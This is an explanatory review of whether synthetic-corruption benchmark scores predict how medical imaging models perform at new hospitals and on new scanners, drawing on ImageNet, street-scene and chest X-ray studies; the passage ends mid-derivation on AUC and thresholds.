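# Do synthetic-corruption scores predict how medical imaging models fail at new hospitals and on new scanners?

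## What a corruption score measures and what it is used to claim

Medical imaging models are neural networks that take an X-ray, a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and return a diagnosis, a probability or the outline of an organ. Developers train them on images from a limited set of hospitals and devices, and measure their accuracy on an in-distribution test set, meaning test images from those same hospitals and devices. Users often work at other sites, where the scanner may come from another manufacturer, technicians may follow another protocol, and patients may be older or sicker. A change in how images are made (scanner, settings, processing, staining or protocol) is called an acquisition shift, and it is only one of the ways hospitals differ.

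A cross-site test measures a model's performance directly, on images from a hospital or device that the developers kept out of training. Researchers must collect the images and establish the correct diagnoses before running the model, which is slow and expensive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*, built a model to detect narrowed heart arteries from photographs of the tongue and face. To test it at a second hospital, they recruited 200 people, photographed them under controlled light, and took the diagnoses from coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination. They also made copies of these photographs with altered brightness, altered contrast and added noise, which required no new patients or angiograms.

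Synthetic corruptions are computed changes to an existing test image that leave its label unchanged. A blurred X-ray of pneumonia is still an X-ray of pneumonia, so the copy needs no new label. A corruption score is a model's accuracy or error averaged over many such changes. Corrupted copies are easy to make and labelled images from a new hospital are scarce, which makes the copies an appealing substitute. Whether they can serve as one depends on what the score averages over and what it is meant to predict.

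### From corrupted copies to a single number

The standard corruption test comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts such as JPEG compression. Each type is applied at five severity levels, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, together called ImageNet-C. The test is meant for models that have not been trained or tuned on these corruptions.

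Averaging raw error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate, since fog hides an object far more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed baseline, the old network AlexNet. With $E_{s,c}$ for the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean over the set $C$ of corruptions are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{base}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{CE}_c ,$$

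usually multiplied by 100, with lower values better.

Suppose a benchmark has two corruptions, noise and brightness. Under noise, a model errs on 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of images as severity rises. These errors sum to 100, and the baseline's sum to 200. Under brightness, the model's errors sum to 60 and the baseline's to 75. Dividing the model's sum by the baseline's gives corruption errors of 50% for noise and 80% for brightness. The mCE is their mean, 65%.

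A second version of the score, the relative mCE, first subtracts the error on clean images, so it measures how much accuracy a model loses under corruption. Suppose the model errs on 8% of clean images and the baseline on 10%. Over five severities, this subtracts 40 from each of the model's sums and 50 from each of the baseline's. The ratio is then 60/150, or 40%, for noise and 20/25, or 80%, for brightness. The relative mCE is the mean of the two, 60%.

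ResNet-50 scores better than the older AlexNet on ImageNet-C mostly because it is a better classifier in general. Its mCE was 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its clean error was also lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich saw next to no progress between the two generations of network.

They nevertheless expected that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are many and varied. But their own definition of corruption robustness is expected accuracy over corruptions weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world, whereas the mCE weights every type equally and adds up the five severities within each type without weighting them. A hospital whose scanner produces slightly noisier images, but never anything like level-5 pixelation, has a very different mix of corruptions.

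Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, carried the recipe over to medicine. Their benchmark covers 12 datasets and 9 imaging modalities, among them chest X-ray, abdominal CT, retinal photography, breast ultrasound and pathology slides, all at 224 × 224 pixels. They chose the corruptions by modality. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation. Chest X-rays and CT also get four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, and shifts of brightness, contrast and gamma (a nonlinear brightness curve) in both directions, while close-up skin images get black corners and overlaid characters of the sort a dermatoscope leaves. Severity is a setting in the code: a brightness factor might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. Because some diseases are rare in the datasets, the error is a balanced one, which averages over classes so that common classes don't drown out rare ones. Averaged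 over all 12 datasets, Di Salvo and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, clean (%) | Balanced accuracy, corrupted (%) | Error relative to AlexNet | Loss relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

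VGG16 is the best model on clean images but loses 14.6 points under corruption. ViT-B/16, a transformer, starts 1.6 points lower and loses only 6.9, so the benchmark adds information that clean accuracy leaves out. ResNet-50 comes out well behind AlexNet, the reverse of the ImageNet-C result, and Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets plays a part. The order of architectures can therefore differ even between two corruption benchmarks built to the same recipe. The study included no cross-site test, so the results don't show which order, if either, would hold at a new hospital.

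*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) describes a later benchmark, MediMeta-C. It applies the same seven generic corruptions, again at five severities, to five medical datasets at higher resolution, giving 175 corrupted test sets. Its baseline is CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions, so an mCE of 90 doesn't mean the same as a 90 measured against AlexNet. The paper's evidence that the corruptions are realistic is that corrupted images differ from the originals in frequency content and in their position in a network's internal representation. These differences don't establish that another hospital's scanner would change images the same way, and the paper has no second hospital to compare with.

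### Equally accurate models that part ways

Corruption scores are needed because accuracy on the in-distribution test set does not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that are equally accurate in-distribution but behave differently under other conditions. Which of these models it returns depends on arbitrary details as well as the training data and accuracy target. The most arbitrary of these details is the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights.

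For their medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease diagnosed from photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting weights at the last stage of training, called fine-tuning. All ten were tested on images from the camera types used in training and from a fifth type that was not. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar set had only 287 images against 3,712, so sampling alone would be expected to add some spread, but a test that allowed for the difference in size still favoured a real effect (one-sided p = 0.007).

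The copies differed more strikingly in calibration, which is the match between predicted probability and observed frequency. For example, about 30% of the eyes to which a model assigns a 30% risk should be diseased. Two of the ten copies had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth camera would therefore get different risk estimates from two models that the developer could reasonably have treated as interchangeable. The evidence comes from one small test set and one held-out camera, so it shows that such divergence happens but is too limited to establish how common or how large it is.

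In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues also ran the experiment on ImageNet-C, using 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seed. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Under pixelation at the highest severity, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread depended on the corruption, and for brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

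Clean accuracy correlated only weakly with the corruption results, and the confidence intervals all included zero. The same was true between corruptions, so a seed that did well under pixelation did not reliably do well under lowered contrast. With 50 networks, such an interval extends roughly 0.3 either side of the estimate, so modest correlations could still exist. Corruption scores do pick up differences between models that the in-distribution test set misses, as a warning system should. But if performance under one synthetic corruption does little to predict performance under another, it would be odd to assume without checking that it does much to predict performance on a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues report no corruption scores for the ten retinal models, so we can't check whether the copies that failed on the fifth camera were also the ones that failed under blur or noise.

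If two copies of a model trained with different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between two different models may reflect only the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 workshop paper, makes this point for medical imaging and adds a term for seed-to-seed variance to an existing estimate of how often claims of superiority are false. A robustness ranking based on one trained copy of each architecture has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because seeds differ much more under corruption than on clean images.

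### What "predicts" can mean

Suppose model A scores 90% on clean images and model B scores 88%. On corrupted copies they score 70% and 75%, and at a new hospital they score 86% and 87%. The corruption test correctly ranks B above A at the new hospital, but it greatly overestimates the drops from the clean scores, which are 4 and 1 points rather than 20 and 13. If the new hospital had a better scanner and the models scored 91% and 92% there, the ranking would still be correct, but both scores would have risen instead of falling.

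These are three separate claims with different uses. Someone choosing between A and B for a given hospital needs to know their order, while someone deciding whether B is good enough to use there at all needs to know the size of the drop. Using the score to predict whether a new device will hurt or help performance requires that it at least get the direction of change right.

For the first claim the usual measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks and computes, for $n$ models without ties,

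$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Kendall's τ counts pairs of models instead: the share of pairs that both tests order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely.

Imam and colleagues happen to supply a good worked case, because they ran the same five models on both MediMeta-C and MedMNIST-C. Their mean corruption errors for two kinds of image were:

| Model | Chest X-ray, MediMeta-C | Chest X-ray, MedMNIST-C | Retina, MediMeta-C | Retina, MedMNIST-C |
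|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MedCLIP | 97.3 | 89.7 | 226.6 | 122.7 |
| BioMedCLIP | 98.4 | 114.7 | 372.3 | 122.3 |
| UniMedCLIP | 97.5 | 107.0 | 100.3 | 126.8 |
| RobustMedCLIP | 78.0 | 61.0 | 134.1 | 133.7 |

On chest X-rays the squared rank differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so τ = 0.60. For retinal photographs the sum is 18, which gives ρ = 0.10, and five pairs agree while five disagree, so τ = 0. The two tests use different datasets as well as different corruptions, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Still, both test robustness to corruption on the same kind of image, and their model rankings for retinal photographs are almost uncorrelated.

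Even the ρ of 0.70 could be due to chance. With five models, 14 of the 120 possible orderings give a ρ of 0.70 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 12% of the time. Many medical comparisons include five models or fewer.

Pooling results across sites or devices inflates rank correlations. If one hospital's images are hard for every model and another's are easy, the correlation over all model-hospital pairs can be high merely because both tests reflect that difference in difficulty. Choosing a model requires the within-shift ranking, the order of models at a single site or on a single device.

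There is also a more basic reason why two tests might agree on the order: good models tend to be good everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a pair of models to show the problem. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead after the shift, but it has lost 14 points to the first one's 5, and it seems wrong to call it the more robust. Their remedy is effective robustness: accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy one would expect from a model with that in-distribution accuracy,

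$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

To get the expectation β, Taori and colleagues take many ordinary models, trained without any special robustness technique, plot their two accuracies against each other, and fit a line (on a transformed scale, since accuracies cannot exceed 100%). In an invented example, if the line gave 70% for a model at 80% and 80% for a model at 90%, the two models above would have effective robustness of +5 and −4 points. An ordinary model sits on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) recounts that training on a random subsample of the data lowers a model's accuracy but keeps it on the line.

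A hospital choosing between the two models should still take the second, at 76%. Effective robustness matters for judging the corruption score itself. If the score orders models correctly only because it tracks their clean accuracy, the corrupted copies add nothing to what clean accuracy already shows. On ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found synthetic tests at most weakly predictive once they controlled for accuracy. This control is hard to reproduce in medicine because they fitted their baseline to 78 ordinary models, and a line fitted to only five would be a poor estimate of how ordinary models perform.

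### Corruption scores as evidence about hospitals

Recent papers often draw conclusions about clinical use directly from tests on corrupted copies of images. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests medical models on 40 types of perturbation, 28 of them specific to a modality, such as metal streaks in CT. It sets five severity levels by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, from at least 0.90 at level 1 down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. This makes different perturbations comparable, but it does not link any level to the effect of a real change of scanner.

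Cui and colleagues offer the results as deployment guidelines. For models that outline organs or lesions, they mainly recommend retraining all the weights rather than using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Corruption reduced the overlap between predicted and true outlines by an average of 0.025 with full retraining and 0.048 with LoRA. In the terms above, the recommendation is a claim about order, and they did not check it at a second site. The scores on clean images would have led to the same recommendation, since full retraining scored best and LoRA worst on all five segmentation test sets, for both models they studied.

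*Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) tested the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose outlining tool, on 1,051 CT slices of the spleen from 41 scans. For each slice, Basu gave the model a box around the spleen derived from the correct outline. Ten perturbations simulated differences between scanners, such as blur for the optics and noise for the detector. The mean Dice score, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.9145 on clean slices, and no perturbation changed it by more than 0.008. Basu takes the small size of these changes as component-level evidence that the model can be relied on across the scanner differences found in multi-site use, but also writes that validation at several institutions, which the study did not include, remains necessary.

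Eight of Basu's ten perturbations raised the score. The strongest blur gave the largest gain, +0.0076, and Basu plausibly suggests that it smooths away noise that confuses the model. But if blur stands for another scanner's optics, the model should do slightly better on a blurrier scanner. That prediction should be tested on a real scanner before anyone relies on it, and so should the reassuring half of the result.

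The tongue-and-face study is more informative than either because it contains both kinds of test. The AUC fell from 0.945 at the first hospital to 0.896 at the second. Altering the brightness of the second hospital's photographs changed the AUC by −0.003, and altering their contrast changed it by +0.004. (The row for Gaussian noise repeats 0.830 in every column, including the one for the change in AUC, and is evidently a misprint.) The change of hospital lowered the AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the effect of either alteration. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model is stable across the imaging conditions of "multi-center real-world applications".

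It is unclear how much of that fall is real. The confidence intervals, 0.905–0.985 and 0.850–0.941, overlap, and elsewhere in the paper the two AUCs are given as 0.9134 and 0.9102, a difference of only 0.0032. If the fall is real, differences in brightness and contrast probably did not cause it. Both hospitals used the same model of camera in a sealed, calibrated light chamber, and Zhao and colleagues had verified that colours matched closely between them. Their perturbations varied brightness and contrast, which the study had carefully held constant across the hospitals.

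## Natural photographs and road scenes: two opposite answers

To check whether a corruption test ranks models correctly, researchers need many models and at least one real shift with reliable labels. Medical imaging seldom has both, but everyday photographs do. Hundreds of trained ImageNet models are public, and several groups have collected new test photographs of the same classes. Two large comparisons came to opposite conclusions. Taori and colleagues found at most a weak link between synthetic and natural robustness on ImageNet. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between the two on street scenes. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group treated clean accuracy.

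### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. Besides the 78 ordinary models, they tested 86 with some robustness intervention (such as training on altered images) and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. (These counts add up to 194, and the paper doesn't account for the other ten.)

The synthetic tests covered 20 kinds of corruption. Most came in two versions, one computed in memory and one read from the public ImageNet-C files, which store the corrupted pictures as JPEGs. The tests also included adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to make a particular model fail.

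The natural tests used only unmodified pictures. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust are collections of video frames. Each was used to measure accuracy on one chosen frame per clip, and then on whichever neighbouring frame the model handled worst, among those that look the same to a person. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. People had reviewed the labels in all of these sets, so an ideal classifier should lose little or no accuracy on them.

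Clean accuracy alone turned out to predict accuracy on the new photographs very well. For the ordinary models, it accounted for practically all the variance on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on the chosen frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on those of YTBB-Robust. With a fit that tight, any quantity that rises with clean accuracy will also correlate with accuracy on ImageNetV2, and corruption scores do rise with it. A raw correlation would therefore have been high almost automatically. Taori and colleagues instead compared effective robustness, the distance from the ordinary models' trend line. They computed it once for each synthetic test and once for each natural one, then correlated the two across the remaining models. Some of the results, using the ImageNet-C files for the individual corruptions, were:

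| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, chosen frame | YTBB, chosen frame | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YTBB, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, averaged | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
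| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial attacks, averaged | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.12 |

If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 means that the corruption average picks the more robust of two models about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It does noticeably better on the video frames. No single row predicts well on every test, though. Scores on brightness and blur correlate best with results on the newly collected photographs, while scores on noise, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks correlate best with results on the worst-frame tests. The second match makes sense because both kinds of test measure whether a prediction stays correct after a change that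 a person would hardly notice. The correlations for contrast and fog even change sign, and models that held up well under lowered contrast tended to do worse than expected on the worst frames.

The brightness result also depends on how the corrupted images were produced. The table's 0.56 and 0.48 come from the stored ImageNet-C files. When the corruption was computed in memory, the correlations fell to 0.34 with ImageNetV2 and 0.11 with ObjectNet. The two versions differ in implementation and in the JPEG compression of the saved files, which people wouldn't normally count as part of "brightness".

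A correlation across models also doesn't mean that improving one score improves the other. A plain ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on clean ImageNet images and averages 41.6% under corruption. The same network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, gets 75.8% and 58.3%. It gains almost 17 points under corruption at nearly the same clean accuracy, but on ImageNetV2 it is still 0.1 points below the trend line. The plain model is 0.8 points below the line, but another plain ResNet-50 in the same list is only 0.4 points below, so little, if any, of the gain under corruption carried over to ImageNetV2.

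There are exceptions. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the chosen frames of YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points over the plain network, though it didn't help consistently on the other natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.35 across all models except the ordinary ones, and 0.76 across those with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training. So whether corruption robustness predicts robustness to a natural shift depends on which models are included as well as on the shift.

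The low correlation in the ImageNetV2 column may partly reflect how little natural robustness varies between models, rather than a defect in the corruptions. Average accuracy under corruption ranges from 18% to 72%, but nearly every model lies within 2 points of the ImageNetV2 trend line. That leaves little variation for any test to predict, and measurement error makes up a larger share of it.

### Choosing the corruptions better

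Taori and colleagues noted that synthetic corruptions that predict poorly on average may still include a selection that predicts well. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) tries to find one. It starts from the observation that some corruptions have nearly the same effect on a network, so a model trained on one kind of noise also copes with other kinds. A benchmark with five noises and one colour change therefore mostly measures robustness to noise.

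Their overlap score measures this duplication. Take three copies of a network, one trained on clean images only (std), one also trained on corruption 1 ($m_1$) and one also trained on corruption 2 ($m_2$). With $R_c^m$ for the share of its clean accuracy that model $m$ keeps under corruption $c$,

$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{\mathrm{std}}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

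Suppose the standard model keeps 50% of its accuracy under noise, the noise-trained model keeps 90%, and the blur-trained model keeps 70%. Blur training then gives half the benefit of noise training, 20 points instead of 40. If noise training gives 30% of the benefit of blur training on blurred images, the overlap between noise and blur is the mean of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

Laugros and colleagues computed this score for all pairs of 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap, which gave six groups. Five of them are spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mix of different types. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions from the same group and 0.10 for two from different groups.

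They then drew thousands of random benchmarks from the groups and correlated each model's accuracy loss on them with its loss on five natural test sets. With six corruptions in a benchmark, the mean correlation was 0.668 if they came from two groups, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Adding more corruptions helped further, up to 0.748 for three from each group, and unbalancing the groups hurt. These findings led to ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a selection of 18 corruptions that covers all six groups equally and has as little overlap within each group as possible. Its correlations can be set beside those of two older benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (the latter counts how often a prediction flips as a picture changes slightly):

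| Natural test set | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, lower and higher value | ImageNet-Syn2Nat |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.561, 0.642 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.437, 0.565 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.511, 0.641 | 0.713 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807, 0.823 | 0.814 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857, 0.920 | 0.794 |
| Mean | 0.650, 0.702 | 0.748 |

The average gain over the better of the two older benchmarks is about 0.05. With 21 models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.87. Comparing two benchmarks on the same models is more precise, but a difference of 0.05 is still weak evidence of an improvement.

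It is unclear whether the advantage would hold for a shift that played no part in the design, because Laugros and colleagues derived and tested their design rules on the same five natural sets and the same 21 models. They did form the groups from the overlap scores alone, and "cover every group evenly" is a simple rule that leaves little room for overfitting. But the table allows something close to a held-out test on ImageNetV2, since the other four natural sets support the same design rules without it. On ImageNetV2, the new selection did worse than both old benchmarks. ImageNetV2 was made by repeating the original collection procedure, so it is arguably the closest of the five to a second hospital following the same protocol. The gains came on drawings, artistic renditions and photographs picked for their difficulty.

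Medical images would need new corruption groups, because a group of colour distortions has no obvious counterpart in a greyscale X-ray.

### Street scenes in real bad weather

Agnihotri and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of a picture to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area covered by either, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. The models were all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They covered 26 pairings of a segmentation architecture with a backbone, the network that extracts features from the picture.

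For the synthetic test, the researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images, at severity level 3 only. For the real one they used ACDC, which contains similar street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations in mIoU were:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, averaged | All conditions | 0.759 |
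| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' worst scores across the 15 corruptions correlated with their ACDC scores slightly more strongly than their average scores did. Correlations were similar for other measures, at 0.782 to 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.688 to 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph real shifts to compare models.

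At face value, 0.759 is a useful correlation. Under the same assumption of normality as before, it means the corruption average puts about 77% of pairs of models in the right order. The individual rows are less reassuring. ACDC's shifts are weather and lighting, which several of the corruptions are designed to imitate, so this test is about as favourable as possible. If the imitation were responsible for the overall agreement, the matched pairs should agree best. The snow pair does, but synthetic frost predicts real fog much better than synthetic fog does. Brightness is also a poor match for night, which is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

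### Clean accuracy as a common cause

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores and report no correction for how well the models do on clean images. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Five models have the following scores, in percent:

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Real bad weather | Corrupted, relative to trend | Bad weather, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
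| A | 60 | 42 | 49 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 65 | 44 | 57 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 70 | 48 | 60 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 75 | 54 | 63 | −1 | −2 |
| E | 80 | 62 | 71 | +2 | +1 |

The corruption scores and the clean scores both rank the models in the same order as the bad-weather scores. Their correlations with the bad-weather scores are 0.95 and 0.98, respectively. The last two columns show how far each model's corruption and bad-weather scores lie above or below the values predicted from its clean accuracy. These differences have a correlation of exactly zero, so the corruption scores add no information about bad-weather performance beyond what the clean scores provide.

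Differences in clean accuracy could explain most of the agreement between the street-scene models' corruption and ACDC scores. If clean mIoU correlated at about 0.87 with both, that alone would account for the whole 0.759 correlation between them (0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76). On ImageNet, clean accuracy was correlated even more strongly than that with accuracy on the newly collected photographs. For segmentation, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group that repeats the ACDC comparison, reports a strong positive correlation between clean performance and performance under the worst corruption. It gives no coefficient, though, and is more guarded when discussing individual results ("some correlation"). Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, which would require only the clean mIoU of the same models.

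In the same benchmark, scores under the worst corruption carried over between datasets less well than clean scores did. The researchers compared segmentation methods trained and tested on Cityscapes with the same methods trained and tested on ADE20K, a more general collection of scenes. Clean performance agreed closely between the two datasets, but performance under the worst corruption agreed only weakly, even though the corruptions were identical.

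The best evidence that the choice of measure matters comes from ImageNet. Laugros et al. and Taori et al. both compared corruption robustness with robustness on ImageNetV2. Laugros et al. found a correlation of at least 0.857 for ImageNet-C, while Taori et al. found 0.25 for an average over much the same corruptions. Both used the same natural shift, so the shift can't explain the difference. Laugros et al. measured robustness by the raw drop in accuracy, which they say is fair when models have comparable clean accuracy, as they say theirs do. But Taori et al. list clean accuracies for models matching the same descriptions, and these range from 62.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 84.2% for a large network trained on Instagram pictures. Subtracting clean accuracy doesn't remove its influence either. In the same list, a ResNet-18 loses 35 points under corruption, while the Instagram-trained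 network loses only 21.

The sets of models also differ, which probably contributes to the opposite answers. The street-scene models vary in architecture and backbone, and in such a set, models that do well on one measure tend to do well on others. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that transformer backbones do slightly better than convolutional ones on clean images and clearly better on corrupted ones, so a few families of models can produce much of a correlation between clean and corrupted performance. Taori and colleagues left the ordinary models out of their correlations and kept those that someone had tried to make robust, often by training on distorted images. Such training can raise a model's corruption score by 17 points without changing its natural-shift score. A hospital comparing two models should therefore ask whether either developer trained on blurred or noisy copies of images,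 because if so, the two corruption scores may not be comparable.

Even if corruption scores ranked models correctly, they would not show how much accuracy each model loses under a natural shift. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the ImageNet comparison at 88.3%, loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2. A network with nearly the same clean accuracy (86.4%) loses 20.7 points on the corruption average. The gap between these drops depends largely on the corruption severity levels, which the benchmark's designers chose without reference to ImageNetV2 or any other particular shift. ImageNetV2 also cannot test whether corruption scores predict the direction of the change, because every ordinary model did worse on it than on the original images.

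## Chest X-ray models under perturbation and at a second hospital

Several hospitals have released large collections of chest X-rays labelled with similar lists of findings, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's images and test it on another's. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) did this in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* and also perturbed the images. Their study comes close to testing whether corruption scores predict how models fail at a new hospital.

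They trained two convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34) and two transformers (ViT and Swin) on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, and used another 38,240 as the in-distribution test set. The cross-site test used 30% of the 183,207 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For the synthetic test, they blurred the images or raised or lowered gamma, contrast, brightness and sharpness, at six severity levels. Performance changed monotonically with severity, so they plotted only one level in each direction.

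### Steadier error rates, equal AUCs

To use a model's scores for detection, someone sets a decision threshold, and the model flags every X-ray that scores above it. The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of X-rays with the finding that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share it flags among X-rays without the finding. Under perturbation, both rates stayed much steadier for the two transformers than for the two convolutional networks. Runs of DenseNet and ViT with other random seeds showed a similar trend. Based on this test alone, a developer would pick ViT over DenseNet.

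The unperturbed X-rays from Boston gave no reason to. Islam and colleagues report AUCs for DenseNet and ViT by patient group. These are the values for White patients, the largest group:

| Model | "No finding", Stanford | "No finding", Boston | Pleural effusion, Stanford | Pleural effusion, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet, no pretraining | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
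| DenseNet, extra augmentation | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ViT | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| ViT, no pretraining | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ViT, extra augmentation | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The perturbation and second-hospital tests disagree mainly because the first compares error rates at a threshold and the second compares AUC. AUC did not separate the models under perturbation either. Islam and colleagues found that it held up in most cases for every architecture, even where the true- and false-positive rates changed. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the difference found under perturbation is absent in practice.

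AUC under perturbation also poorly predicted how AUC would change between hospitals. It hardly changed under perturbation, but moving to Boston lowered it by 0.05 for "no finding" and raised it by 0.02 for pleural effusion in both models.

### AUC and the fixed threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Write $s^+$ for the score of a random X-ray with the finding, $s^-$ for one without it, and $t$ for the threshold:

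$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-),\qquad \mathrm{TPR}(t)=P(s^+>t),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t)=P(s^->t).$$

Suppose darkening the images adds the same amount $\delta$ to every score. Then $s^+$ and $s^-$ keep the same order, so AUC doesn't change. The true-positive rate at threshold $t$ becomes $\mathrm{TPR}(t-\delta)$, as if the threshold had moved to $t-\delta$.

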